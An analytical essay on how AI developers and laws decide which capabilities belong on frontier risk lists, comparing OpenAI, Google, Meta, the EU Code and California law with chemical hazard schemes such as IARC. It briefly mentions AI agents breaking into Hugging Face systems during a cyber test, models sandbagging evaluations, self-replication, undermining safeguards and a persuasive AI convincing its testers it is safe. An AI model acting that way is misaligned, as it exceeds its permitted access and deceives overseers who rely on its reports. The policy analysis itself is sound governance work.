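# What criteria should decide whether a capability belongs on a frontier risk list

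## What a frontier risk list is and what membership does

A frontier risk list is the set of capability areas that an AI developer or a law singles out for testing and safeguards because they could lead to severe harm. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The lists are short. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The lists also change, and two leading companies have changed theirs in opposite directions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) dropped persuasion. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was adding harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour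 in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the addition as a category for persuasiveness, so at least one outside reader saw it as roughly the area OpenAI had just dropped.

One of the companies may have made a mistake, or each may have applied its own criteria correctly, in which case the criteria need examining. OpenAI's own two lists also differ. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Harmful manipulation is one of that document's four risk areas, but it is not on the list OpenAI wrote for itself.

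Both lists appear in documents called frontier safety frameworks or policies, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

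### What follows from listing

Putting a category on the list commits the developer to a series of tasks, starting with a threat model, which describes who could use the capability to cause which harm, and by which steps. This can require substantial research. For cyberattacks, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years. Google's staff divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The threat model for manipulation is less developed. Google started from an existing classification of harms and concentrated on the domains its own experts judged least remote, and it calls research in the area "nascent".

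The developer derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These are the levels at which safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement.

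Developers next test the model before releasing it. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold a little below the critical one, so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

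When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google requires a review of the remaining risk before external release. At its critical levels, the review must include a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

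Finally, the developer publishes its results. For major deployments, OpenAI has committed to disclosing the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro has a table with a verdict for every domain. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, so it reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. In manipulation, it did better than a baseline without generative AI but showed no significant gain over earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold.

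OpenAI has since taken one model through the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Further tests confirmed the Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and released the model on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's written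 rules halt further development of a Critical cyber model until the company has specified safeguards that meet the standard. In practice, the company held back a large training run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI made all of these judgements itself, and it released the model less than four weeks after saying it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

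Membership does not always bring the full sequence, and a category can be on a list in name, or for testing, well before anyone has worked out how to protect against it. OpenAI's governance framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives manipulation its own threat models, outside testing and a threshold assessment of about eleven pages, twice the length of the one for weapons. However, its chapter on misuse safeguards has tests only for cyberattacks and weapons.

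### What an unlisted capability still gets

Developers still address risks they leave off their lists. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it pointed to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, which prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies also forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and its investigators look for influence operations among its users. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being. Google handles risks outside its framework through its general safety practices.

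A capability can also have provisional status. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a category for capabilities that it studies but has not yet set separate thresholds for. Its models must still refuse dangerous requests about building these weapons, and OpenAI tests whether they do.

An unlisted capability may still get a good deal of attention, but without a threshold, no test result can hold up a release under the framework. Outsiders also get no regular report showing whether the company tested for the capability. Monitoring for misuse begins only once people have access. OpenAI argues that monitoring is the better way to address influence operations. The argument has some force, because a campaign runs across many accounts and messages, and a laboratory test of a single model will not show it. But the argument fails if the model's weights have been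 published or stolen, because the developer then has no usage to monitor.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Chemical regulators distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm under some circumstances. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people. Risk is the probability and size of the harm that results from hazard and exposure together.

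Household bleach can burn the eyes and throat, and it gives off poisonous chlorine gas if someone mixes it with an acidic cleaner. The hazard is the same whether the bottle is sealed in a locked cupboard or open on the floor next to a toddler, but the risk is much higher in the second case because exposure is much more likely.

An AI capability's hazard is its capacity to cause harm, and its exposure depends on who can use it, how widely, and under what safeguards. When OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers, it reduced the exposure but not the hazard, because the underlying model could still find just as many flaws. Google similarly treats small private deployments as potentially much less risky than large public ones. Its term "inherent risk", the danger a model would pose without protections, is close to hazard, and "residual risk" is what remains with protections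 in place.

The translation is imperfect because bleach usually burns the person who splashes it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Persuasion is closer to the bleach case, at least when a chatbot persuades its own user. An account of exposure to a capability therefore has to cover both the people who can use it and the people they can affect with it.

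### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about frontier risk lists often mix up three questions. The listing question is whether a category belongs on the list. The threshold question is whether a given model has reached the dangerous level within a listed category. The safeguard question is whether the protections around that model are good enough. Google's framework handles these as separate steps, and the answers can differ. Manipulation was on Google's list when it tested Gemini 3 Pro, but the model fell short of the threshold, so the framework required no special safeguards. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list, Astra crossed the threshold, and the company found the safeguards sufficient. Persuasion is no longer on OpenAI's list, so the threshold and safeguard questions don't arise for it under the Preparedness Framework.

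A good reason to leave a category off the list has to concern the category itself, for example that no foreseeable model could cause the harm, or that the harm would not be severe. Whether today's models are anywhere near dangerous is relevant to the threshold question, not the listing question. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If that had been grounds for removal, OpenAI would have removed both categories along with persuasion. It kept them, and within seventeen months it had a model at the Critical cyber threshold.

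"Our monitoring would catch it" answers the safeguard question, and it has the same defect, because safeguards can lapse and differ from one company to the next. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release is harder to classify. It is partly a claim about safeguards, but it is also a claim about listing, because it implies that tests before release would reveal little about this kind of harm. If that is true, listing manipulation would bring much less benefit.

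### Two ways to get the list wrong

A developer can list a capability that would never have caused severe harm, or omit one that does.

The burden of a needless entry depends on how capable models are. While they remain below the threshold, the developer has to produce threat models and run tests. Once a model crosses it, the burden grows quickly, as it did with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company also paused some training for two weeks, though this was in response to an incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious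 connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's acknowledgement that the limits would block some defensive work by agencies and businesses. These measures gave some protection because Astra can break into well-defended software, but they would give none if the capability were harmless. A long list also spreads the same evaluators over more categories, and OpenAI defends its high bar for severity on the ground that the worst risks should get proportionate attention.

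Leaving a dangerous capability off the list can allow the harm to happen, and it leaves developers less time to prepare. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical. Six months is very little time to build a threat model, tests and a tier of safeguards from nothing. OpenAI had been working on all of them for years because cybersecurity was already on its list.

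A needless entry is also easier to notice than an omission, because it produces repeated negative test results and the people it burdens complain. Researchers may still study an omitted capability, as OpenAI does with persuasion, but nobody is obliged to test each new model for it. It therefore seems fair to add entries more readily when they require only testing, and to be stricter when they require expensive safeguards.

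### The chemical schemes

Regulators of chemicals have faced the same choice for much longer. Six of their schemes are useful for comparison:

- The IARC Monographs, in which the World Health Organization's cancer agency has judged since the early 1970s whether substances and other agents can cause cancer.
- The US Report on Carcinogens, a list that Congress ordered in 1978 and that the National Toxicology Program prepares.
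- The US hazardous air pollutant list, which Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act in 1990 along with a procedure for changing it.
- EU chemicals law, chiefly two regulations of 2006 and 2008 on the registration, restriction, classification and labelling of chemicals.
- The Stockholm Convention, a treaty of 2001 against pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, with schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients that member states must declare and open to inspection.

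Regulatory lists of substances are useful for comparison because officials have had to record, over decades, why they added a substance and, more rarely, why they removed one. Manufacturers and campaigners have contested those reasons in hearings and in court. Frontier safety frameworks date only from September 2023, and OpenAI's published explanation for removing persuasion from its list consists of one paragraph and a change log entry.

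## The criteria AI developers and laws use now

OpenAI's original 2023 framework covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, but had no general test that a category had to pass. The April 2025 version removed persuasion and included OpenAI's first published criteria for membership, a five-part test. OpenAI was still applying that version in September 2026, according to *Path to Astra*, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

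### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls a full entry on its list a Tracked Category. To become one, a capability must create a risk that is all of the following:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI in this area leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
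4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using the tools and resources of, for example, 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The fixed 2021 baseline captures increases in risk that build up over many releases. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon by a tenth. No single release looks alarming next to the one before it, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI does not use 2021 everywhere, however, and its High threshold for AI self-improvement compares the company's researchers with their own output in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that models would already have been very close to that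 threshold in April 2025 if OpenAI had measured from 2021.

OpenAI credits Meta in a footnote. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published two months earlier, required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI copied the last two criteria almost word for word and added the date to "net new". It replaced "catastrophic", which Meta had defined only as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, with "severe", which it defined with figures. It also made measurability a separate criterion. Meta's plausibility criterion had included a weaker requirement, that the developer be able to define a threat scenario it could simulate.

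The two companies also apply the criteria to different things. Meta starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and works back to the capabilities that would make them possible, on the grounds that the outcomes people want to prevent change more slowly than the technology does. OpenAI starts from areas of capability. This matters for an area as broad as persuasion, where many harms would fail the criteria and perhaps a few would pass. Under OpenAI's wording, one severe threat model is enough to satisfy the third criterion, so persuasion could still belong on the list even if most of its uses are mundane.

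Other developers appear to reason similarly. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains the choice of risks by large-scale harm, a credible pathway to it, and effects that "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible". The words "could be" make this last condition looser than OpenAI's criterion, which requires the harm to be instantaneous or irreversible.

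OpenAI also created a provisional tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
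- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Some Research Categories are on the list because OpenAI cannot yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken protections against other risks. A model that sandbags, for example, can make a biology test worthless. For every Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Some categories also have immediate consequences. If a model reaches High in any Tracked Category and shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

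### What changed in April 2025, and the reasons OpenAI gave

When OpenAI applied the new criteria to its old list, it split the model autonomy category into three. It promoted AI self-improvement to a Tracked Category because, it said, this capability presents a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", namely an acceleration of AI progress that would be hard to follow. It demoted long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough.

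OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories. It explained that a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. In effect, nuclear weapons failed on measurability, and the physical barriers raised some doubt about plausibility. OpenAI did not argue that the harm would be small.

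The third change removed persuasion from the framework. The only reason OpenAI gives is that the framework is for risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Most of its explanation describes how it handles persuasion outside the framework. OpenAI also says that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentions its support for C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives no further reason.

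OpenAI therefore never said which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The wording suggests that it fails on severity, as does the fact that persuasion did not become a Research Category. A capability that failed only because its harms were slow or hard to measure could still have qualified for research, as nuclear weapons did, but one whose worst outcome fell short of severe harm could not. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" place a risk in one of the two tiers, so it could have left persuasion out of both because other risks were a higher priority.

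Mowshowitz read the decision differently and could find only the fifth criterion as a technical ground for it, because OpenAI seemed to regard the harms of persuasion as ordinary and reversible. It is hard to say which reading is right, and this makes the decision difficult to challenge. A critic would look for evidence that manipulation could cause a war or a financial panic if severity was the obstacle, but would ask how long people stay persuaded and whether institutions can recover if the obstacle was reversibility.

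OpenAI had previously treated persuasion as something it could test. Under its 2023 framework, it rated GPT-4o borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other three categories, and it also rated o1 and GPT-4.5 medium in persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI would release a model, so a High rating in persuasion would have blocked a release. But the levels above medium were much higher, and a medium rating was no evidence that a model was close to them. Mowshowitz describes the old High level as roughly the skill of someone who can change a whole country. At Critical, the next level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

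Several specialists who spoke to Goldman and Kahn objected to the removal. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. But a safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, found it reasonable to rely on terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is less clearly defined and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. As an example of persuasion that may be beneficial, Goldman and Kahn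 cite research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

The anonymous researcher makes a better case than the one OpenAI published, by naming a criterion, measurability, and explaining why measurement is difficult. But this case supports demoting the capability to a Research Category more than removing it, because OpenAI had created that tier partly for capabilities it could not yet measure well.

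### Google's scenarios and levels

Google surveys a wide range of risks, using its own research and outside work, and selects the domains where it thinks future models are most likely to cause significant or severe harm. It has no published checklist for choosing them. For each domain, Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. That minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for the threshold at which its strictest rules apply.

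Google's method has an advantage over OpenAI's because a risk does not have to meet every criterion on a list before anyone works on it. But it is harder to check, because Google gives no figure for severe harm and outsiders cannot tell why it left out a domain it considered. With OpenAI, outsiders can argue that the company misapplied its own criteria.

Google used this method to add manipulation to its list, although the evidence was weak. It labels its only level for manipulation "exploratory" and warns that it may change the level substantially. A model reaches this level only if its power to change beliefs and behaviour is reasonably likely to add expected harm "at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues presented the addition as putting Google's earlier research on the mechanisms of manipulation into practice.

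Google acknowledges that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion makes speed and irreversibility a condition for listing a capability. Google instead uses these considerations to decide how well to protect the model's weights, and concludes that they count against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation. It still recommends the same security level, "2+", for manipulation as for cyberattacks and weapons, and reserves higher levels for models that can accelerate or automate AI research.

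Google's order of reasoning seems better to me than OpenAI's on this point only if adding a capability to the list can require little work, so lower tiers matter.

In April 2026 Google added the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. (OpenAI's Tracked Categories, by contrast, are its top tier.) There are two such levels so far. A model reaches the one for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. It reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness if Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the remaining risk, but it does not need the full safety case that a Critical Capability Level requires. Google has no Tracked Capability Level yet for manipulation or cyberattacks, but it may add more as its threat models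 develop.

The two companies' lower tiers therefore serve different purposes. OpenAI's Research Categories cover risks it does not yet understand well enough, and most have no thresholds. Google's new levels cover smaller harms and have thresholds and safeguards. Manipulation could fit either kind of tier, since researchers are unsure how to measure it and many of its likely harms are moderate.

### The legal definitions

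Developers no longer choose their lists entirely by themselves. The European Union finalised its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code gives a general definition of systemic risk and lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

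The general definition has three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. Significant impact includes effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code then has six contributing characteristics, which make a risk more likely to count:

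- it grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the number of people the model reaches
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
- it can set off further harms
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can trigger it

The Code also lists speed and irreversibility, but only as factors to weigh, so a slow, reversible risk can still qualify if it reaches enough people. Covering manipulation is now compulsory, but it was not in every draft. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that the draft at the time had downgraded testing for disinformation and threats to democracy to voluntary, and that some Members of the European Parliament had objected.

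California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The harm threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but a propaganda campaign that people ran with a model's help would not count, however much damage it did.

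OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both laws. The framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including those above California's thresholds, and its four risk areas match the Code's. In it, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

OpenAI's entry for manipulation has little content so far and no tiers. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three areas, but for manipulation it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach. It says it has no tiers because the area is exploratory, but it wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. Its preference for monitoring after release is probably the more important reason.

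The two lists could be consistent. A manipulation campaign that caused $5 billion in damage would far exceed California's figure but fall well below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) also described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The manipulation entry is therefore evidence of what European rules require, but only weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind.

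### Who lists what

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its first framework, adds loss of control to a list that already included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also provisionally lists outcomes that need more research before Meta can measure them rigorously. Meta loosened its test for the role of AI too. Under the first framework, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it is enough that the model would substantially contribute to one.

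| Area | OpenAI, own list (2025) | OpenAI, legal list (2026) | Google (2026) | Meta (2026) | EU Code (2025) | California (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes, no separate tiers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if autonomous |
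| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | No separate area | No separate area | No |
| Loss of control | Research only, in part | Yes | Yes, partly in lower tier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes, no tiers | Yes, exploratory | No | Yes | No |

All six lists include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Three also include manipulation, but those three are not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal list follows the Code. Google added manipulation two months after the EU finalised the Code. The Code may have influenced the timing, although Google attributes the change to its own research.

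### What the five criteria wrongly exclude

A capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so wrongly judging that it fails one is enough to keep it off the list. If OpenAI wrongly rejected one dangerous capability in ten on each criterion, and the mistakes were independent, it would reject about four in ten overall. The real error rates are unknown, but requiring all five criteria will tend to leave some dangerous capabilities off the list.

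The plausibility criterion excludes dangers whose pathway nobody has worked out. The 2023 framework had a place for "unknown unknowns", and Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for replacing it with a promise to revise the framework once such dangers become known. The criticism is fair, but a developer can't write a threshold for a danger it can't describe, so a general search for surprising capabilities would work better than an entry on the list. The more practical problem is that OpenAI applied the criterion unevenly. It accepted self-improvement although it expected "hard-to-predict" consequences, but demoted autonomous replication because the threat model was immature. Persuasion should pass this criterion easily, since governments already run influence operations and it is easy to see how a more persuasive model would help them.

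Measurability is the criterion most likely to exclude a capability for the wrong reason. Whether a test exists depends partly on how much work people have put into building one, and capabilities left off the list attract less of that work. A severe risk can also be hard to measure. OpenAI ranks the potential severity of nuclear risks well above that of radiological ones, but it can't test for nuclear risks properly without access to secrets. It makes sense to require a valid test before setting a threshold that can stop a release, but less sense to require one before admitting that a category is dangerous. For persuasion, OpenAI's earlier ratings and Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show that some measurement is possible, although neither establishes that a high score predicts severe harm in the world.

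The severity bar is useful because it has numbers, but it counts only deaths, grave injuries and money. A stolen election might not involve any of these on the required scale, though many people would consider it a catastrophe. The Code allows for such cases by including fundamental rights and society as a whole, but this makes it much vaguer. Small harms that add up are another difficulty. California counts only single incidents, so a million frauds of $10,000 each would not qualify, although together they would cost $10 billion. OpenAI's definition has no such rule, but OpenAI does not say over what period, or across how many events, it would add up the damage. This matters for Radsch's point about children, because grave harm to one child is far below the bar, but grave harm to thousands would meet it if OpenAI counts separate cases together.

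How much the net-new criterion excludes depends on how one describes the outcome. In 2021, foreign propaganda could already influence voters, but a small group could not hold a separate, personalised conversation with each of ten million voters, at least at a price it could pay. Because OpenAI counts a new scale, actor or cost as new, almost any capability can pass if a determined advocate describes it and fail if a determined opponent does. The criterion works only if the threat model specifies the scale, actor and cost before anyone judges novelty. It should be used to exclude harms to which frontier AI adds very little.

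Speed and irreversibility raise the most difficult case. The criterion is less strict than it first appears, because a slow harm can still qualify if it has no remedy. Asbestos would probably qualify, since the cancers it causes appear decades after exposure and are rarely curable. Self-improvement also qualifies, as a potentially irremediable risk. The criterion excludes harms that develop slowly and that people could, in principle, repair. Mowshowitz concedes that this exclusion makes some sense, because there is less need to prepare in advance for a harm that society can deal with after it starts.

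The weakness in OpenAI's criterion is the phrase "in principle". To remedy a harm, people must notice it, agree that it is a harm, and act in time, and successful manipulation can interfere with all three. Mowshowitz argues that people might not undo the effects of a highly persuasive AI because it would have persuaded them not to, and that such an AI could convince its testers that it was not dangerous. Convincing testers would take a model far more persuasive than those rated medium in 2024 and 2025, but keeping people from undoing its effects would take much less. Voters who have been misled about a candidate may learn the truth within a month, but by then the candidate may have won a term of several years. Whether the harm is remediable depends on whether it is the false belief or what people did because of it, and OpenAI's criterion doesn't specify which.

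## Choosing between a hazard list and a risk list

A hazard list includes anything capable of causing harm, whatever the exposure, while a risk list includes things based on the harm people can expect at actual or foreseeable exposure. Cancer agencies have argued for decades about whether exposure should count when they decide what to list. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it pointed to its usage rules and monitoring. These may reduce how much of the harm reaches people, but they do not change what a persuasive model could do.

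### Why IARC leaves risk to others

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) keeps the best-known hazard list. In the preamble to its Monographs, IARC (2019) distinguishes cancer hazard from cancer risk and limits its verdicts to hazard. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a form of radiation or an occupation such as painting. Expert working groups judge how strong the evidence is that an agent is a hazard, and put the agent in one of four groups: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, the first three groups contain 135, 98 and 329 agents.

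IARC lists hazards even when the risk looks low in some settings. It reasons that low exposure may be widespread, so a small risk to each person can add up to many cases, and that exposure levels in many populations are unknown. An earlier version of its preamble, quoted critically in the Genetic Literacy Project's *IARC adds to ‘risk’ vs ‘hazard’ confusion*, added that new uses could raise a risk that is very low today. IARC also wants to keep the science separate from policy. It expects a hazard finding to trigger some action, either directly or after a risk assessment, but it makes no recommendations about regulation because options and priorities differ between countries.

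IARC's groups grade how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer, not how dangerous the agent is, but people often read more into them. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, and two agents in Group 1 can differ enormously in the dose needed to cause a tumour. An agent in Group 3 is not necessarily safe, and often researchers have not studied it enough to tell. IARC is partly to blame for the confusion, because until 2019 the title of the series described it as an evaluation of "carcinogenic risks".

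Exposure does affect which agents IARC evaluates. IARC selects agents for review based on evidence of human exposure and some suspicion that they cause cancer, according to *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, an account by IARC staff. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, add that the staff consider how common and how intense the exposure is. A potent carcinogen that existed only in one laboratory would therefore probably never reach a working group.

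### Processed meat and tobacco

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as ham and hot dogs, in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. A working group of 22 experts had considered more than 800 studies of red and processed meat and concluded that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers for the public, explains that processed meat, tobacco smoking and asbestos are not equally dangerous just because they are in the same group.

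Processed meat and smoking carry very different relative risks. An analysis of ten studies estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 4 people in 100 would otherwise develop the disease, eating that much would raise the number to about 4.7. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts smokers' risk of lung cancer at 15 to 30 times that of non-smokers.

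The yearly deaths differ too, by a factor of about 30. WHO cites estimates that diets high in processed meat cause 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, air pollution more than 200,000, alcohol 600,000 and tobacco about 1 million. These figures already include exposure, because they depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat as well as on how much it harms each of them.

Red meat better illustrates how little you can infer about risk from an IARC group. IARC put it in Group 2A, a step below processed meat, because the evidence from human studies was limited. But if the link is causal, red meat may cause 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat does. A health ministry deciding where to spend money would want that estimate, while a scientist asking whether the causal question is settled would want the group.

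### Aspartame and glyphosate

The aspartame case shows that a hazard verdict and a risk verdict can sound contradictory and both be reasonable. In July 2023, IARC and JECFA announced their findings on the sweetener together in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic, citing limited evidence in humans. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives run by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reaffirmed an acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 milligrams per can. Ireland's food safety regulator, the FSAI, explained in *Aspartame* (2023) that IARC had assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA had assessed the risk to the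 public from its use in food.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is a harder case. IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2017 that it was not likely to be carcinogenic to humans. The EPA says in *Glyphosate* that the conclusions differ because IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, whereas the EPA assesses the risk at the real-world exposures it expects.

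That is only part of the explanation, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and IARC also disagreed about the hazard itself. EFSA concluded that glyphosate probably was not a carcinogenic hazard. It used five valid animal studies that IARC had not considered, all sponsored by industry. It gave little weight to tumours that appeared only at doses near or above what the animals could tolerate, or that did not recur in similar studies. IARC relied mainly on published evidence and also looked at commercial products, which contain other ingredients. In 2016, a joint WHO and FAO meeting on pesticide residues came closer to separating hazard from risk. It could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it thought glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people.

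Saying "they asked different questions" can therefore be a way to avoid arguing about evidence. The same could happen with AI. If one company lists manipulation and another does not, it's worth checking whether they disagree about what a model could do, or only about how many people the manipulation would reach and which safeguards it would get past.

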